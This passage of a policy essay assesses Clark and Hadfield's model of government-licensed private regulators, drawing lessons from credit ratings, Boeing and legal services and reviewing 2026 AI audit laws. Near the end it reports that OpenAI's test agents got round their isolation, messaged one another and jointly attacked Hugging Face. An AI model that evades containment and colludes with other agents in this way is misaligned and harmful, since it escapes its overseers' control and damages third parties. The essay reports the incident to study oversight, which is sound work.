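**Credit ratings.** In the 1930s, American regulators began using private ratings to decide which bonds banks could buy. From the 1970s they tied many more financial rules to the ratings of a few approved agencies, so borrowers needed a good rating to reach much of the market. Yet the government set no accuracy standard and protected the agencies from lawsuits over bad ratings. A 2006 law gave the Securities and Exchange Commission some oversight but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. In the 2008 crisis, the agencies downgraded whole classes of mortgage securities from the top grade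 to junk almost overnight.

Clark and Hadfield are right that the credit rating case doesn't refute superregulation, because it had neither a required outcome nor an effective superregulator. They also blame weak competition and suggest limiting market share. The Fitch study makes such limits look risky unless the government first measures how accurate the ratings are. Clark and Hadfield themselves cite evidence that S&P recovered from a blow to its reputation by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

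They also show that the threat to revoke a licence can be weak. So many rules relied on the approved agencies that removing one would have been very disruptive, and the agencies had little to fear. Even after the crisis, the oversight office that Congress created could not bring its own enforcement cases, and its annual reports did not name the agencies that broke the rules.

**Boeing.** The FAA let aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. Before 2004, the FAA appointed engineers inside each company who reported directly to it. Under the programme that followed, each company chose and managed these people itself. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after software Boeing had added behaved in ways pilots had not been properly trained to handle.

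This was self-regulation, with no independent private regulator. Clark and Hadfield suggest that manufacturers could instead have spun out a safety company, which the FAA would oversee. Such a company would not take orders from Boeing's managers, but it would depend heavily on Boeing's business if Boeing were its main client. The aircraft industry has so few large manufacturers that formal independence would not guarantee independence in practice.

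The FAA's part in the failure is more damaging to the model, since a superregulator would have a similar job. Government investigators had repeatedly warned that the FAA was not supervising the people who did its work. They found one inspector who was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff and had reviewed the work of nine in a year. In 2012 they confirmed complaints that FAA managers had overruled staff who tried to hold Boeing to account, including by rejecting a recommendation to remove one of the programme's administrators at Boeing. Hadfield and Clark blame poor funding and accept that their model "cannot fix a lack of political will". Companies would pay the private regulators, but the government would still have to fund its oversight of those regulators properly.

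**Medical devices.** The international audit programme has more of the features of superregulation, since its auditors compete for business and answer to several governments. Clark and Hadfield point out that these auditors also have more to lose, because losing recognition would shut them out of a global market.

That is a reason to expect good results, but the programme's growth doesn't prove them, because manufacturers would also join a programme with lenient auditors. A better test would compare recalls and injuries among similar devices from manufacturers inside and outside the programme. Governments could also repeat a random sample of audits without warning, as in Gujarat. Officials now watch audits in person, which shows whether an auditor can do the job properly but not whether it does so unobserved.

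**Legal services.** The Legal Services Act of 2007 created a system very close to superregulation in England and Wales. Parliament set the objectives, and the Legal Services Board approves and oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers, of which there were nine when Clark and Hadfield wrote. Anyone who wants to do certain kinds of legal work, such as representing clients in the higher courts, must get a licence from one of these bodies and pay its fees. The board can intervene if a regulator is failing and can seek to cancel its approval.

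New kinds of legal business won about a third of the market within three to six years. They were more innovative than traditional firms and had more satisfied customers. But the Act had also allowed lawyers to go into business with non-lawyers, which a single government regulator could have permitted too. Competition between regulators probably contributed little to these results, because there was so little of it. Most of the regulators grew out of the old professional bodies, and each was tied to a title such as solicitor or barrister. A solicitor who wanted a different regulator might have to retrain. Clark and Hadfield admit that these regulators mostly kept their old methods.

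The same ties weaken the board's ultimate sanction, closing a regulator, because most solicitors would have nowhere else to go if theirs closed. They also make it hard to tell which regulator protects the public best, since solicitors and barristers do different work. Clark and Hadfield think better design could have made switching easier, which seems plausible. But because switching is hard, competition between regulators, the main idea of superregulation, has barely been tried even in the closest existing example.

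### What carries over to AI

The easiest lesson to apply to AI is to recheck the private regulator's work. A developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, so a government could repeat a random sample of the regulator's tests on the same system. This is easier than rechecking a factory, whose emissions may change between visits. Rechecking would expose a regulator that skipped tests or invented results, but not a danger that the regulator had never tested for. That was less of a concern in Gujarat, where everyone knew which pollutants to measure.

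Competition between private regulators looks safest where mistakes are discovered quickly, as drone crashes would be. Frontier AI is more like the bond market, where a bad judgement can go unnoticed for years. A New York garage that failed a car at inspection risked losing one of many customers, but a private regulator that failed a frontier developer's model might lose a large part of its income, because there are few such developers.

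These cases provide almost no evidence that private regulators develop better methods of regulation, which is the benefit Hadfield cares about most. The auditors in Gujarat and the garages in New York followed the authorities' procedures, and the medical device auditors apply government standards. The legal regulators had more freedom but did little with it. Private AI regulators might be more inventive, since they would be new organisations working on unsolved technical problems.

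A government could try to keep private regulators inventive without letting companies choose their own regulator. It could license several regulators with different methods, assign companies to them, and send more work to those that did best in its rechecks. The regulators would then compete for the government's approval instead of their clients'. They would be under less pressure to cut costs, though, and the government would have to set their fees. Gujarat's researchers could work out a fair fee from the known cost of taking and analysing samples, but nobody has a comparable price list for testing a new AI model.

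## What AI laws have adopted, and what practice shows

In September 2026 California enacted the first American law for designating private organisations as experts in assessing AI risks. Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored the bill, SB 813. The original version was fairly close to Hadfield's model. Private certifiers would have set their own requirements, and developers who met them would have received a legal reward. Legislators removed the reward and most of the certifiers' powers before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill.

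### How SB 813 changed

The 2025 version of the bill, as officially summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for keeping the risks of the AI it certified at an acceptable level, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control. Once designated, an organisation would have certified models and applications, and decertified any that fell short of its requirements.

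The bill offered developers legal protection as a reason to seek certification. If someone sued a developer over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. A lenient certifier's approval would earn the same presumption as a strict one's, so the bill also gave developers a reason to choose a lenient certifier. The only safeguards against this were the Attorney General's minimum requirements and conflict-of-interest rules.

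Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposed a similar bargain in 2025 in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Both schemes replace Hadfield's requirement that every company hire a regulator with an offer of legal protection. That offer would attract developers that fear being sued, but a reckless developer could stay out.

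The next version of SB 813 dropped the presumption, renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs), and added a state commission. By June 2026, the bill called for the commission to have seven members and write two sets of standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). One set would cover compliance with state law, and IVOs would use the other to identify AI systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum.

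This moved much of the technical work back to the state. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Hadfield makes much the same argument against detailed government rules.

Legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards from the bill on 24 August. The state Senate gave final approval on 30 August, 37 to 0, and Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

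### What the signed act does

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. As in Hadfield's model, private organisations can develop rival methods, and the state decides which organisations to approve.

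But the act sets no outcome for those methods to achieve. An IVO assesses a model's risks and chooses how to measure them, and the developer decides what to do about the findings. The IVO cannot impose requirements or collect fines, so it is an auditor rather than a private regulator.

The act also doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. IVOs can therefore compete only for developers that want an audit. One reason a developer might want an audit is that a court hearing a claim of harm from AI may treat it as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This is worth much less to a developer than the presumption in the 2025 version.

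The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. It has to consider failure to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Hadfield's superregulator revokes licences because of bad results, which the act does not list as a ground, though an agency could perhaps stretch "competence" to cover an IVO that kept approving dangerous models.

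The agency also would not routinely learn those results. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, its funding and any changes to the information in its application, but it need not report how many models it assessed, what it found or what later went wrong. Without that information, the state could not tell which IVO's methods worked best.

An IVO may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rules out the crudest kind of bribe but leaves in place the incentive that spoiled Gujarat's pollution audits, because a developer that dislikes one IVO's report can hire another the following year.

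Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the agency must set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. AB 1405 therefore restricts who can sell such audits, and SB 813 lets the state vouch for some of the sellers, but neither law requires developers to buy an audit.

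### Whether to approve auditors before requiring audits

In a letter to McNerney, the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), a trade group, argued that California should decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what an audit should examine before it chooses auditors. It warned that choosing them now might favour methods that later prove poor. BSA would rather have companies assess the impact of their own high-risk systems and run risk management programmes. OpenAI, a BSA member, nonetheless supported both bills, according to Xinhua.

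California's recent history is the best answer to BSA. Legislators there had repeatedly tried and failed to require AI audits. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but the final law did not. In 2025, four business and technology groups opposed audit requirements partly on the grounds that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no settled standards or professional rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who could audit and how. If legislators won't require audits until there are trustworthy auditors, and few people will become auditors until somebody has to hire them, the state has to act first.

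BSA's complaint about qualifications is harder to dismiss. The act does not require an IVO to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work or methods that outsiders have validated. The agency could add such conditions, but requiring a long record would exclude the start-ups that Clark and Hadfield hope to attract. Testing applicants directly would be better, for example by planting faults for them to find.

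BSA also wants California to rely on international standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark's objection to leaving political choices to such bodies applies here, but it is a reason for government to set goals, and the signed SB 813 contains none. Supporters of the June version had a stronger case. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, praised that version because the state would set the desired outcomes and independent experts would check whether AI systems achieved them. Legislators removed that division of labour in August.

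The act gives weight in court to an audit performed under a standard "identified" under the act, but BSA is right that it does not establish who identifies these standards or how. Developers might buy audits because they fear looking careless without them, and courts might then have to decide which audits qualify.

Another trade group, TechNet, warned that a developer could face different rules in each state, since Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and Connecticut a pilot programme. Hadfield would address this by having states recognise the same private regulators, even if the states' goals differ. Under SB 813, the agency would align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, which would help, but the bill doesn't provide for California to accept an IVO approved by another state.

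### Bills that make audits compulsory

Illinois took the opposite approach to California's. Its legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, and by July the governor had signalled that he would sign it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it as largely a copy of California's SB 53 with mandatory audits added. A developer of large AI models with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, and the Attorney General could read the full report.

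The committee doesn't mention licensing these auditors, who would have to follow generally accepted auditing standards. The developer would write the plan that the auditor checks, so an auditor could confirm that the developer had followed the plan without judging whether the plan was good enough.

A federal proposal came closer to superregulation. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. A federal centre would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and suspend or revoke their licences for breaking the act's requirements. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO to report twice a year, and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The IVO would judge both whether the developer's safety plan was adequate and whether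 the developer followed it.

| Proposal | Who sets the safety goal? | Does the government approve the private bodies? | Must developers hire one? | Why might a body lose approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superregulation | Government | Yes | Yes | Its clients miss the goal |
| SB 813, 2025 version | Certifier, within state minimums | Yes | No, but certification brings legal protection | Its three-year term ends without renewal |
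| SB 813 as signed | Nobody | Yes | No | Misconduct, conflicts of interest or poor work |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly the developer | No licensing described | Yes, every year | Not applicable |
| Great American AI Act draft | Mostly the developer | Yes | Yes, twice a year | It breaks the act's requirements |

The federal draft includes the licence, the compulsory purchase and the threat of revocation. It lacks a measurable outcome that the government could use to compare one IVO's clients with another's. The centre would receive audit results, so it would know more than California's agency will. But if two IVOs disagreed about what counts as an adequate safety plan, developers would have a reason to prefer the less demanding one. To prevent this, the centre would need its own view of what is adequate.

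### California's next step

Nine days after Newsom signed SB 813, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the governor had ordered agencies to draft new safety rules in response to alarm over rogue AI systems. He also told them to put SB 813 and AB 1405 into effect faster. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the resulting report, which came out on 18 November.

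The recommendations go much further than the act. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification of their models during training, development and deployment. The state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

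Compulsory outside testing fits Hadfield and Clark's bioweapons example. The report also calls for a goal set by the government and a duty to submit to private oversight, two parts of Hadfield's model that SB 813 lacks. Hadfield was an adviser, but that doesn't show that she agreed with every recommendation.

The plan will resemble superregulation more closely if its standards specify an acceptable level of risk, because private organisations can then compete to find better ways of achieving it. If the standards specify tests instead, these organisations will become inspectors who apply government methods, like the medical device auditors. Legislators worried about an immediate danger may well prefer to specify tests, because it is easier to check whether a company has run a test than whether a rare disaster has become less likely.

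Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to act on the recommendations after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). California lawmakers soon followed with the Assure Act, introduced on 7 December. It would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). State officials could also halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report (*California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms*, 2026). The wider package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*,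 2026).

Auditors who work inside a company could see problems during training that an annual visit would miss. But they would also work every day alongside the people they were judging, as Boeing's in-house certifiers did, so it is especially important who chooses, pays and can remove them.

### Who could do the work

All these proposals need people who can investigate a frontier developer, and a recent case shows how difficult that is. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents when they hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

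OpenAI let in two outside investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, along with about 1,300 very long records of what individual agents had done and thought. This was too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

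METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the investigators relied on a model from the same family as those in the attack. A model might share the blind spots of related models, or be lenient towards them. An investigator could use a rival company's model instead, but OpenAI might not want to send a competitor its unredacted records.

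The sum is less than a tenth of one per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which Illinois would require audits. Salaries would add to it, but frontier developers could clearly afford investigations on this scale. For a small non-profit the bill is large, and METR avoided it only because the company under investigation covered it. SB 813 allows an IVO to charge market rates but has no specific rule on free computing, so the agency would have to decide whether such a gift creates a conflict of interest.

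OpenAI also controlled the investigators' access. It chose the dates they could examine, and it excluded its own handling of the incident and an earlier series of incidents in training. It could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also praised its openness, and it invited them back twice to fill gaps they had found in the data.

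Wijk and colleagues admit they knew that a difficult investigation might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. But their admission shows that even an evaluator that charges nothing can have a reason to be accommodating, because the company can refuse to let it in next time. Theories of capture based only on fees and bribes leave out this incentive.

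A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure. The Illinois bill and the federal draft both include one, but SB 813 does not. In June 2026, Anthropic, one of the companies that would be regulated, proposed going further. Under its framework, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and the developer's most capable models, and could publish concerns about how the developer had treated the evaluators. Government money or a pooled fund would pay for their work, so they would not depend on any one developer.

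Anthropic's plan resembles the Gujarat experiment, except that each developer would still hire its own evaluator. A state could instead assign evaluators at random if it had enough of them. At first it might have only a few, and demand is growing. News From The States (2026) reports, in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Governments will also need some of the same experts to check the evaluators' work. If a law required audits before more people had learned to do them, developers could end up buying whatever audits were available, including bad ones.
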